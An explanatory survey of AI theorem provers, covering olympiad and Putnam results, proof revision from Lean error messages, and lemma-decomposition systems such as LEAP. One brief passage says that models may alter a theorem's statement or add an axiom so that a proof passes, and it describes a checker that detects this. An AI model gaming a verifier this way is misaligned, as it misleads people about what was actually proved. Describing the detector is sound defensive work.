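Yuclid uses the same two kinds of reasoning as AlphaGeometry's engine, rules and linear algebra, but is up to 500 times faster. Much of the gain comes from avoiding unnecessary work. Before deducing anything, Yuclid checks the diagram's coordinates to see which rules could apply. If two triangles are not similar in the diagram, for example, it never tries a rule that requires them to be. It also stores the partly reduced form of each equation it has failed to prove, so it can resume from there once it has new facts.

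It adds a table of squared lengths to the algebra. This lets the engine use the fact that AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when

AC² + BD² = AD² + BC²

The equation is linear in the squares, so Gaussian elimination can handle it. When B and C are the same point, the equation becomes Pythagoras' theorem.

To improve Yuclid, the team looked through its generated training data for problems with at most four points that had needed an extra point, and turned several of them into new rules. On the standard set of 30 IMO problems, Yuclid solves 17 without any added points, compared with between 14 and 16 for the engines described earlier. It processes the whole set in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core if the diagrams are ready. Adding the law of sines would solve one more problem but make the engine about ten times slower, so the team leaves it off.

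### Five problems at the 2025 olympiad

People translated the six problem statements by hand. The five problems outside geometry all asked for an answer as well as a proof, as Myers (2025) points out in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, a thread on Lean's chat forum. A language model with programming tools proposed candidate answers for these five. Tudor Achim, the company's chief executive, explained in another thread on the forum, *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), that the prover received the final answer but none of the reasoning behind it.

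Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5. Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of grid points with lines. Human proofs often use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but tedious to justify in Lean. Aristotle instead used an algebraic argument about derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place.

In two other problems it introduced definitions that the statement did not suggest. Problem 3 concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Aristotle defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1 and used it in several lemmas. Problem 5 is a game between two players, and there it defined the function

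f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1)

which approaches 1/√2 as k grows and helps to show which player can force a win. It first proved one of the bounds for this problem with calculus, then replaced that proof with a call to `nlinarith`.

Aristotle did not solve Problem 6, and neither did the other AI systems that reached gold level that year. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in each row and each column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The minimum is 2,112, far fewer than the 4,048 tiles needed for the obvious arrangement, which leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal arrangement needs six tiles, but five are enough if four dominoes surround a central 2 × 2 tile like a pinwheel. A prover needs the minimum before it can begin, and must then show that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Harmonic later shared its formal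 statement of the problem with the answer left blank, but did not explain at which stage Aristotle had failed.

The difficulty of the 2025 problems makes the result hard to compare with AlphaProof's. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the five solved problems were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof solved in 2024, and that Problem 6 was significantly harder.

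Harmonic disclosed that the model had more than 200 billion parameters, that many copies of the lemma pipeline ran in parallel, and that some went through several rounds of revision. It did not publish the running time or total computation. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked about the running time in Meiburg's thread and got no answer there. Harmonic released the proofs on 28 July, twelve days after Myers posted his own Lean versions of the problems, so the running time was at most roughly twelve days.

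### How much of this Lean had checked

In its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic emphasized that the proofs "did not require human checking". But readers in Meiburg's thread soon found that the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 used `native_decide`. This tactic compiles a calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result through an additional axiom. Lean's kernel does not check the calculation, so the user has to trust the compiler, a much larger program.

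The calculations were minor. The one in Problem 3 established that 2³ is the highest power of 2 that divides 8, and one in Problem 4 established that {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Kim Morrison reviewed all the uses by hand and found them correct. But Myers considers a proof that needs this kind of review an informal solution, and he said the same of geometry proofs that take the order of points or the direction of angles from a diagram. By that strict standard, only the proofs of Problems 1 and 5 were formally verified.

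Achim replied that the tactic rarely gives wrong results and that Harmonic could turn it off with little loss of performance. There is no real reason to doubt the five solutions, but the published files did not provide the verification "down to foundational axioms" promised in the announcement.

Aristotle's proofs were very long. One reader measured the proof of Problem 1 at 96,000 characters, about twice as long as the longest IMO solution in Mathlib's archive. Myers, who wrote the two longest solutions in the archive, still found Aristotle's proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's.

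### The other entries in 2025

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered a second system that wrote Lean proofs. The system, Seed-Prover, generates a whole proof and then revises it. The technical report, *Seed-Prover* (2025), reports that it solved five of the six problems, and Achim and colleagues credit it with a gold-medal score, but the company's announcement, ByteDance Seed (2025), gives an official score of 30 points, which is silver.

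In the first three days, Seed-Prover solved Problems 2 to 5 and found the right construction for Problem 1, and the IMO's graders gave two points for that construction. It completed the proof of Problem 1 four days later, which would have raised its total to 35, the gold threshold, but was too late for the official score. Problem 2, the geometry question, took two seconds after people had translated it. Problems 3 and 4 each took three days.

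OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, entered models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that its model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Willison notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think also worked without tools and within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced its official result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

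| System | Proofs written in | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aristotle | Lean and a geometry language | Problems 1–5 | not disclosed |
| Seed-Prover, official | Lean and a geometry language | 30 points | three days |
| Seed-Prover, extended | Lean and a geometry language | Problems 1–5 | four more days |
| OpenAI's model | ordinary language | 35 points | two 4.5-hour sessions |
| Gemini Deep Think | ordinary language | 35 points | two 4.5-hour sessions |

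Even the two formal results are not strictly comparable, because each company wrote its own Lean statements and the wording can affect the difficulty. Myers's version of Problem 1 uses lines in the plane, for which Mathlib had little ready-made support, while a version about whole numbers might be easier to prove. Myers had urged the companies to agree on a common set of statements. Achim answered that there was no official AI competition and so no official Lean version. According to Myers, the IMO had been willing to supply one, but the participating companies wanted the problems only in English.

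### The 2026 olympiad

The first perfect scores by AI models came a year later. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 in Shanghai. A model from Huawei also got a perfect score, according to 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026).

Nvidia's entry did less well but is far better documented. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model and no theorem prover. The first round produced 384 attempts at each problem. Two of the versions then each judged every attempt eight times, and the program accepted a proof only if it was rated complete and correct all 16 times. Otherwise, the program returned up to 16 of the best attempts to the models with the judges'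 criticisms and requested 192 revised proofs. A larger panel chose which of the finished proofs to submit.

The official graders gave the system full marks for four problems and one point each for Problems 3 and 6. Its total of 30 was one point above the gold threshold, which was much lower than in 2025. All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their session. The complete run used about 4,800 GPU-hours and generated 2.3 billion tokens.

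On the formal side, MechGeo proved Problem 2 in Lean, a much narrower result than Aristotle's five problems the year before.

### Whether olympiad points still require a prover

A system no longer needs a theorem prover to win a gold medal. The natural-language systems of 2025 scored as well as the formal ones or better, took hours instead of days, and did not need anyone to translate the problems. Publicly available models can do this too. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 check and revise their own proofs, and each model solved five of the six problems. Picking the best of 32 ordinary attempts had given accuracies between 21% and 38%.

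Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver received the 2025 Putnam problems as the exam began, proved eight of the twelve in Lean before time ran out, and proved the other four afterwards. This weakens the argument that provers are too slow.

The olympiad also has a team of expert graders, which most users of a mathematical system don't. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of them explains that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but a messy or unusual one takes more work because the graders have to decide whether it is valid and how serious each gap is. Achim and colleagues argue that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard as writing one.

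At the end of the contest, the model judges in Nvidia's system gave its proofs about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. The team later had a separate group of models grade the same proofs, and it made the same mistake. An error of two points in 42 is small, but it fell on the two hardest problems, where a user would most want a reliable grade. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, in which case adding more model judges would not help much.

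Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it sounds. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician observes that the reader of a Lean proof need only understand the terms in the theorem's statement. Someone must still check that statement, which is usually easier for a contest problem than for new research.

The output of a formal system can also show exactly how far a proof attempt got. In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) gave Aristotle the hardest problem of the 2009 IMO, on which contestants averaged 0.168 points out of seven. A grasshopper makes n jumps to the right, each of a different length. There are n − 1 forbidden points on the line, and the grasshopper's final landing point is not one of them. The task is to prove that the jumps can be ordered so that the grasshopper never lands on a forbidden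 point.

Aristotle's plan was to take the order of jumps that maximizes the sum of the permitted landing points, then consider swapping two neighbouring jumps. If the grasshopper is at P and its next two jumps are x and then y, swapping them changes only one landing point, from P + x to P + y. If P + x is forbidden, then P + y must be forbidden too, since otherwise the swap would give a larger sum. To finish the proof, Aristotle had to show that these swaps yield at least n different forbidden points, which is a contradiction because there are only n − 1.

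After about eight hours, Aristotle had proved four lemmas about the swaps but not the final count, and the main theorem still contained a `sorry`. This single run is little evidence of how often Aristotle fails on such problems. Anyone who opens the file can see that the theorem is unproved and which four lemmas they can rely on.

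## Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover: models trained to repair rejected proofs

AlphaProof and Aristotle check each tactic as they go, so a failed step loses little work. When a model writes a whole proof before checking it, Lean can reject hundreds of correct lines because of one misspelled lemma name. Starting over would discard the correct parts, so since 2023 researchers have trained models to revise a rejected proof using the proof assistant's error message.

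### What an error message reveals

Lean can report syntax errors, type mismatches, unknown identifiers, failed tactics and unsolved goals, according to *OProver* (2026), which describes a prover trained on such messages. How much a message helps depends on what is wrong with the proof.

Syntax errors and wrong lemma names are the easiest mistakes to fix. Lean reports where the mistake is, and the rest of the argument may be fine. A search of Mathlib will often find the correct lemma name.

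When a tactic fails, Lean shows the hypotheses and the goal at that point, but not what would have made the tactic succeed. In the earlier proof that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2, the goal was true, but `nlinarith` needed the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. The error message doesn't mention (a − b)², so the model has to supply that fact itself.

A false intermediate statement produces much the same message. If the sketch for 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 completes the square with 5/14 instead of 5/28, the tactic `ring` fails, and Lean shows the two sides multiplied out, with −10a on the left and −20a on the right. Comparing the coefficients shows that the statement is false, but Lean reports only that the goal is still open. Confirming that a goal is false requires a proof of its negation.

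An unworkable plan may cause no error, because Lean accepts a sketch whenever the unproved lemmas imply the theorem, however hard those lemmas are to prove. Lean also doesn't detect when a model has changed the theorem or added an axiom that makes it easy to prove. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a separate program that checks for such changes by converting the original statement and the finished proof into syntax trees and comparing them.

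### Baldur

The method goes back to work on the Isabelle theorem prover. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023) trained two versions of Google's Minerva, one to write a complete proof from the theorem's statement and the other to write a new proof from the statement, a rejected proof and Isabelle's error message.

One of their examples concerns a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The task is to show that applying f to the sum of g(a), over all a in a set A, gives the sum of the values f(g(a)). The natural proof adds the elements of A one at a time. Baldur's rejected attempt began:

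```
proof (induct A)
```

Isabelle pointed to this line with the message "Unable to figure out induct rule". Ordinary induction on sets works only for finite sets, and the theorem does not assume that A is finite. An accepted proof, which Baldur wrote in a separate attempt, names a rule that covers both possibilities:

```
by (induct A rule: infinite_finite_induct)
   (simp_all add: assms)
```

The rule leaves three cases. The sum over an empty set is 0, and Isabelle also defines the sum over an infinite set as 0, so both of these cases follow from f(0) = 0. In the third case, A gains one element x, and the claim follows from f(g(x) + S) = f(g(x)) + f(S), where S is the sum before x is added.

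The team made training data for the second model by running the first on every theorem in the training set and keeping the failed proofs with their error messages. The target was always the human proof, so the second model learned to write a good proof after seeing a bad one rather than to make small corrections.

A revision takes as much computation as a fresh attempt. With equal computation, sixteen fresh attempts proved 34.8% of 6,336 theorems, while eight fresh attempts with one revision each proved 36.3%. A model trained to revise without seeing the error message did no better than fresh attempts, which suggests that the message accounts for the gain. The gain was small, though, compared with that from showing the first model the lines that precede the theorem in its file, which raised the score to 40.9%.

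A second revision also helped slightly. One attempt with two revisions proved 26.2%, compared with 25.4% for three fresh attempts. Isabelle reports only the first error, which is usually in the opening lines, so the model had little practice with later mistakes.

### How Goedel-Prover-V2 learned

Two years later, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, applied the method to models that reason at length before they write Lean. They released two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the failed attempt and Lean's errors, then writes a complete new proof. In the main experiments, it can do this up to twice.

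A model learns little from problems that it always solves or never solves, so the team generated new ones of suitable difficulty. Some came from failed proofs, where Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns an unsolved goal and its hypotheses into a separate statement to prove, which is often easier than the original theorem. Since the goal may be false, the team also added its negation to the collection.

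Other problems come from a general language model, Qwen3-32B, which writes simpler versions of problems the prover has failed on and harder versions of those it has solved. One suggestion in its prompt is to change the variables. If a problem is about positive numbers with a + b + c = 1, setting a = 1/x, b = 1/y and c = 1/z turns the condition into

xy + yz + zx = xyz

A model trained for translation then writes each new problem in Lean, and other model calls check the translation, discard trivial problems and look for false ones. The team had good reason to check, because people who examined a sample of unsolved problems from an existing collection found that over 80% were wrongly formalized.

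The first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The team then added examples of successful revisions, some written by that model and some by the team's own model. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to make a first revision of a failed one. The team left out tasks that the model never solved or solved more than three-quarters of the time.

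This training had a side effect. As single attempts became more reliable, they also became more alike, so the score for 32 attempts could fall while the score for one attempt rose. The team's remedy was to average the trained model with the one it started from, number by number:

θ_final = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Here θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after training, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.75, a parameter that training moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.5 after averaging. The averaged model keeps most of what it learned but produces more varied proofs. Lin and colleagues found that averaging helped more when the model could also revise its proofs.

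### What the revisions were worth

These are the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on miniF2F's test problems:

| Attempts per problem | Fresh proofs only | With up to two revisions each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| 128 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 1,024 | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| 8,192 | 92.2% | not reported |

Comparing the rows directly overstates the benefit of revision, because an attempt with two revisions can contain three proofs. Thirty-two such attempts can contain up to 96 proofs, and they score 90.4%, no better than the 90.5% for 128 fresh proofs. Revision looks better with larger budgets. With 128 attempts, or at most 384 proofs, it scores 91.9%, slightly more than 1,024 fresh proofs. All these differences are small, since one problem is worth 0.4 points.

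The better evidence comes from an experiment that allowed up to five revisions per attempt and a context about three times as long. With 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs, the model averaged 92.7%, more than it scored with 8,192 proofs written from scratch. Withholding Lean's error messages lowered the score considerably, as it had for Baldur, and withholding the model's earlier reasoning lowered it slightly.

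On PutnamBench, the model solved 43 problems with 32 fresh attempts and 57 with revisions, a proportionally much larger gain. There is no published score for 96 fresh attempts, so part of this gain may also come from the extra proofs. With 184 attempts and revisions, it solved 86.

High scores on miniF2F are also weaker evidence of skill at olympiad problems than they seem. Lin and colleagues found at least three IMO problems in the benchmark whose formal version was easier than the original or did not match it. A 1981 problem defines a function f recursively and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). The miniF2F version requires only a proof that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3, which is one step of the solution.

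### Seed-Prover: keeping the lemmas that work

A model that rewrites its whole proof can break parts that were correct. Seed-Prover, ByteDance's system at the 2025 olympiad, reduces this risk by writing separate lemmas before the main theorem. In that style, the earlier inequality looks like this:

```
lemma step1 (a : ℝ) :
    28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 = 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 := by
  ring

lemma step2 (a : ℝ) : 0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 := by
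  positivity

theorem example_ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  linarith [step1 a, step2 a]
```

Lean can check each lemma separately. If the proof of `step1` fails, `step2` is still proved, and the program stores it for later attempts, including those that follow a different plan.

*Seed-Prover* describes three levels of effort. At the light level, the system makes 8 to 16 attempts at a problem, with a limit of 8 to 16 revisions each. It bases the revisions on Lean's errors, the lemmas proved so far and the model's own summary of what it has tried. In an hour or two, this level can prove Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, which the model could otherwise prove only with 8,192 attempts. Some revisions corrected Lean syntax, and others replaced the whole approach.

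The medium level adds a second loop. When a revised proof still contains difficult unproved lemmas, the system works on each one as a separate problem and uses any it proves in the main attempt. On PutnamBench, the light level solved 201 of 657 problems, and the medium level brought the total to 331 with much more computation.

At the heavy level, the model starts without a plan and writes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, the model might guess that the function is increasing, or periodic, or never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each conjecture. After several days it has thousands of proved facts, and it gives the model a few hundred of the most promising. The ranking favours facts that were hard to prove, because these often turned out to be crucial. The system needed this level for Problems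 1, 3 and 4 in 2025.

### Seed-Prover 1.5: calling Lean in the middle of a proof

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes the next version, a model that can send Lean a single lemma to check while it is still reasoning, before it has a complete proof. It can also search Mathlib and run Python code. Lemmas that Lean accepts stay available for the rest of the attempt. Each attempt allows up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens.

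The model learned when to make these calls through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. During training, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, even though the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10. The model made fewer trial-and-error calls and wrote shorter attempts.

On its own, this model proved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, compared with 331 for the first Seed-Prover at the medium level, which used far more computation. It also proved 57 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, up from 35. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of calling Lean earlier, because the new model also had further training and new tools.

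For harder problems, ByteDance adds two other models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a Lean sketch of lemmas. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the system breaks the lemma into smaller ones. If it disproves the lemma, the sketch goes back for revision. The complete system solved 580 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours.

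### Later provers and the form of the feedback

Researchers have not settled how much of its history a model should see. OProver gives its model only the latest proof and Lean's messages about it, along with similar proofs from a growing store. *Compile to Compress* (2026) takes the same approach and reports strong gains at a fixed budget. It argues that very different failed proofs lead to a small number of error types, so the model can choose a repair without a long history. Lin and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for keeping more history, since their model did a little worse without its earlier reasoning.

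Useful repairs are also rare in OProver's training data. Only 164,000 of 1.07 million recorded runs involved a repair, and these gave 280,000 examples. OProver's 32-billion-parameter model solves 93.3% of miniF2F and 11.3% of PutnamBench with 32 attempts. LongCat-Flash-Prover, with 560 billion parameters, solves 97.1% and 41.5% with larger budgets. The complete systems differ in size, data and search, so the scores don't isolate what the feedback contributed.

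General-purpose models can now use a checker's feedback without special training, but the usual format is inefficient. Error messages give a file and line number, so the model must open the file to find the error, and every edit shifts the lines below it. In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead store an Isabelle proof as a tree in which each step carries its own goal and errors. Their agent needed 3.9 to 8.9 times fewer tool calls than an Isabelle agent from Amazon on problems that both solved. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, it solved all of miniF2F at an average cost of $0.17 per problem.

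### Twenty revisions against 128 attempts

In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a specialized prover and a general model in the same revision loop, using 30 olympiad-style problems that experts had written in Lean. Each model made 128 independent attempts in one setting, and in the other made one attempt that it could revise up to 20 times.

| Model | 128 attempts, no revisions | One attempt, up to 20 revisions |
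| --- | --- | --- |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 36.6% |

When revising, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved two problems instead of three, and Gemini solved eleven instead of six. The revising setting allowed at most 21 proofs per problem, about a sixth as many as the other setting. Goedel-Prover-V2's drop doesn't show that feedback made it worse, because it wrote far fewer proofs and a difference of one problem in 30 could be chance. Gemini's result is much stronger evidence about the effect of feedback, because it nearly doubled its score with fewer proofs allowed.

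Kung and colleagues conclude that, besides writing Lean well, a model revising proofs has to interpret errors and keep track of a long exchange, which general models practise on many other tasks. Goedel-Prover-V2 was also at a disadvantage because its reinforcement learning covered only first revisions, while this test allowed twenty.

### When the plan is wrong

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. It tries induction, assuming that the first n odd numbers add up to k² for some k, then adding the next one, 2n + 1. It now has to show that k² + 2n + 1 is a square, but the assumption doesn't give the value of k. Lean reports an unsolved goal at the end of the proof, and rewriting the last lines won't solve it.

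The solution is to prove a stronger statement, that the sum is exactly n². The next sum is then n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². This changes the statement at the top of the proof, far from the error Lean reported, so a model that corrects only the lines Lean flags will never make the change.

Local repair is still useful when the plan is sound. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system that replaces each faulty block of a proof with `sorry`, proves the missing piece as a separate theorem and puts it back. Lin and colleagues tried a similar method and gained one or two percentage points on miniF2F with the same budget. Local repair fails if the missing piece is false, because it can't be proved.

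A disproof settles whether a lemma is true, so Seed-Prover 1.5 sends the sketch back when it finds one. Its sketch-writing model also learned to avoid false lemmas. In training, another model checked every lemma for errors, and one false lemma was enough to reject the whole sketch. When a lemma resists both proof and disproof, the system can't determine whether it is too hard or needs more time, so most systems rely on a limit. When generating training data, LongCat-Flash-Prover first revises the attempt with the fewest errors, then switches to a sketch with lemmas if the revisions run out. Aristotle rewrites its list of lemmas after each round.

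Some bad plans never produce an error. Kung and colleagues found one on Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam after they switched off the part of their system that reviews plans. The goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. The model expanded the definitions to get a new lemma, then reversed the expansion to get a second lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted each step because the goal follows from itself, and the system repeated the same decomposition until its budget ran out.

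*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language and can abandon plans altogether. Rethlas tries several ways of dividing a problem and notes where each one gets stuck. If they all fail, it looks for an obstacle they share, such as a missing piece of background theory, and uses it to draw up new plans.

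## LEAP: a general-purpose model with a shared record of lemmas

LEAP uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model with no special training as a prover, for every part of a proof. The model plans the argument, writes and corrects the Lean code, and reviews its own plans. Kung and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the system in June 2026. The model solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition when it ran inside LEAP, but none of them on its own in 128 attempts at each.

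LEAP adds both a procedure for dividing a theorem into lemmas and a record of every lemma the model has proposed or proved. The idea comes from Lean Blueprint, a tool that mathematicians use to plan large formalization projects such as the one for Fermat's Last Theorem. A blueprint is a proof plan in ordinary language that links each lemma to its Lean code and includes a graph of the dependencies between lemmas.

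### One cycle

LEAP starts with the theorem as its only open goal. The model first tries to prove the goal directly. It writes an argument in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and revises the result, using Lean's error messages and a search of Mathlib.

If that fails, the model writes a blueprint that reduces the goal to new lemmas, then turns the blueprint into a Lean sketch. Only the new lemmas may contain `sorry` in the sketch, so proving all of them completes the proof of the goal.

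One published example starts from an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … with c₀ ≠ 0. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots. LEAP's sketch defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and picks a k that is at least 2 and greater than K. Apart from two easy facts about this choice, it needs two lemmas:

- If the polynomial does not have fewer than k distinct real roots, it has exactly k, and its degree is k.
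- In that case, k ≤ K.

Since k is greater than K, this is a contradiction. The second lemma is the hard part, and LEAP wrote a new blueprint for it with seven smaller lemmas. Call the roots x₁, …, xₖ, and let zᵢ be cₖ times the product of all the roots except xᵢ. Then

z₁² + … + zₖ² = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ = K

z₁ · z₂ · … · zₖ = ± cₖ · c₀ᵏ⁻¹

The product is a nonzero integer, so its square is at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, k positive numbers whose product is at least 1 have a sum of at least k, so K ≥ k.

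A sketch has to pass two checks. Lean confirms that the goal follows from the lemmas, and the model, in a separate call, reviews whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof. If the sketch passes, the program adds the lemmas to the record as new goals, unless that would make a goal depend on itself. It then runs the same cycle on each new goal. The search is depth-first, so it follows one plan down through its lemmas and goes back to try another only when it gets stuck.

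### Sharing lemmas between plans

LEAP's record is an AND–OR graph, like the one Aristotle searches, but it connects lemmas and plans instead of proof states and tactics. Several plans can use the same lemma.

Suppose the theorem is that 240 divides p⁴ − 1 for every prime p greater than 5. The model factors p⁴ − 1 as (p² − 1)(p² + 1) and proposes two lemmas, that 24 divides p² − 1 and that 10 divides p² + 1. It proves the first. The second holds for p = 7, 13 and 17 but fails for p = 11, since 11² + 1 = 122. The model needs another plan, such as proving that 24 divides p² − 1, 2 divides p² + 1 and 5 divides p⁴ − 1. The record already has a proof of the first lemma, so the model only has to prove the other two. Without a shared record, it would have to prove the first lemma again.

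The waste grows when lemmas build on one another. For example, if there are eleven lemmas, L₀ to L₁₀, and each one from L₂ onwards depends on the two before it, a program that proves L₁₀ without reusing earlier proofs has to complete 177 proofs, while a program with a shared record completes 11.

The model may also add lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but a later one might. The graph for Problem A6 of the 2025 Putnam, for example, includes several lemmas that the final proof does not use.

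### A circular plan that Lean accepts

Problem A5 of the same competition is about the pattern of rises and falls in a permutation of 1, …, n. The alternating patterns occur most often. For n = 3, for example, two permutations rise and then fall (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1), but only one rises twice. At one point in the proof, LEAP had to show that two sets of permutations, here called A and B, have the same size. With the review switched off, the model produced the circular plan described earlier, which has this form when simplified:

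```
lemma again : Nat.card A = Nat.card B := by
  sorry

lemma middle : V.card = S.card := by
  rw [card_a, card_b]
  exact again

theorem goal : Nat.card A = Nat.card B := by
  rw [← card_a, ← card_b]
  exact middle
```

Two other lemmas, `card_a` and `card_b`, state that V has as many elements as A and that S has as many as B. Given such an equation, the tactic `rw` replaces the left side with the right, and the arrow ← reverses the direction. The proof of `goal` therefore changes a statement about A and B into `middle`, a statement about V and S. The proof of `middle` changes it back into `again`, which has exactly the same statement as `goal`.

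This can't lead to a false theorem, because `again` still contains a `sorry` and its proof can't cite `goal`, which comes later in the file. But the program treated `again` as a new lemma, so its rule against circular dependencies did not apply.

Comparing the text of the statements would catch this circle, but not a lemma like `middle`, which restates the goal in other terms and is no easier to prove. Kung and colleagues found that LEAP needed two runs to solve A5 with the review and failed in all eight runs without it. They tested this on only one problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often the review matters.

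### Hilbert and Numina-Lean-Agent

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) had already combined repeated decomposition with a specialized prover. Hilbert gives each theorem to the specialized prover first, because it is cheaper to run. If four attempts fail, a general model writes a proof sketch and turns each gap into a separate theorem, which the specialized prover also tries to prove. The general model then checks whether the remaining theorems are true and correctly stated, and tries to write short proofs of them. Anything still unproved goes through the same process, up to five levels deep. If gaps remain after that, Hilbert starts a new decomposition.

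Hilbert's results depend more on the general model than on the prover. With Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, but only 88 using the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b. Changing the prover had little effect on miniF2F, where Hilbert scored 99.2% with Goedel-Prover-V2 and 98.4% with a much smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

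Hilbert has no shared record of lemmas, so it can work on nearly the same subgoal repeatedly. It checks whether a subgoal is true, so the circular lemma in A5 would pass if the original goal was true. In its review, LEAP also checks whether the lemma makes the problem easier.

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used much less structure. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, to tools for inspecting Lean proof states, searching for theorems, requesting ordinary-language proofs and consulting other models. The agent decides which tool to use and when. With Claude Opus 4.5 and no tool for ordinary-language proofs, it solved four of the 2025 Putnam problems. Adding that tool, which runs on Gemini 3 Pro, brought the total to eleven.

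The last problem was A5, where the agent kept getting stuck on one lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the conversation had become too long for the model to follow its instructions. They gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context and a hint from GPT-5.2, and this worked. LEAP separates lemmas this way from the start, whereas Numina-Lean-Agent's developers had to notice the difficulty and add the mechanism.

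### The 2025 Putnam competition

Kung and colleagues ran the first five systems in this table themselves. The other two results come from the systems' developers.

| System | Problems solved | Total reported time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 0 of 12 | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 0 of 12 | not reported |
| Hilbert, two runs | 4 of 12 | not reported |
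| Aristotle, two runs | 9 of 12 | not reported |
| LEAP, two runs | 12 of 12 | 822 minutes |
| AxiomProver | 12 of 12 | 2,682 minutes |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 of 12 | 3,889 minutes |

Hilbert's result is surprisingly low given that it solved 70% of PutnamBench and had up to seven days for each run. Its general model may have recalled published solutions to the older PutnamBench problems, although twelve problems are too few to be sure. Aristotle's score depends on the run. Liu and colleagues report that it solved ten problems, including B5 and B6 but not B4. In Kung and colleagues' later test, it solved B4 but failed B5 and B6. It did not solve A5 in either test.

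The running times don't show that LEAP's design is faster. The systems used different models, and Numina-Lean-Agent's Claude Opus 4.5 was older than LEAP's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Numina-Lean-Agent also did everything in sequence, while AxiomProver is a group of cooperating agents. A single problem can also account for much of the total time. A5 took Numina-Lean-Agent 2,040 minutes, more than half its total, compared with 518 minutes for AxiomProver and 122 for LEAP.

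Computing use is also hard to compare. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists about 105 million tokens across the twelve problems, and LEAP used about 28 million, but the counting methods differ. Liu and colleagues give only approximate budgets of $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5.

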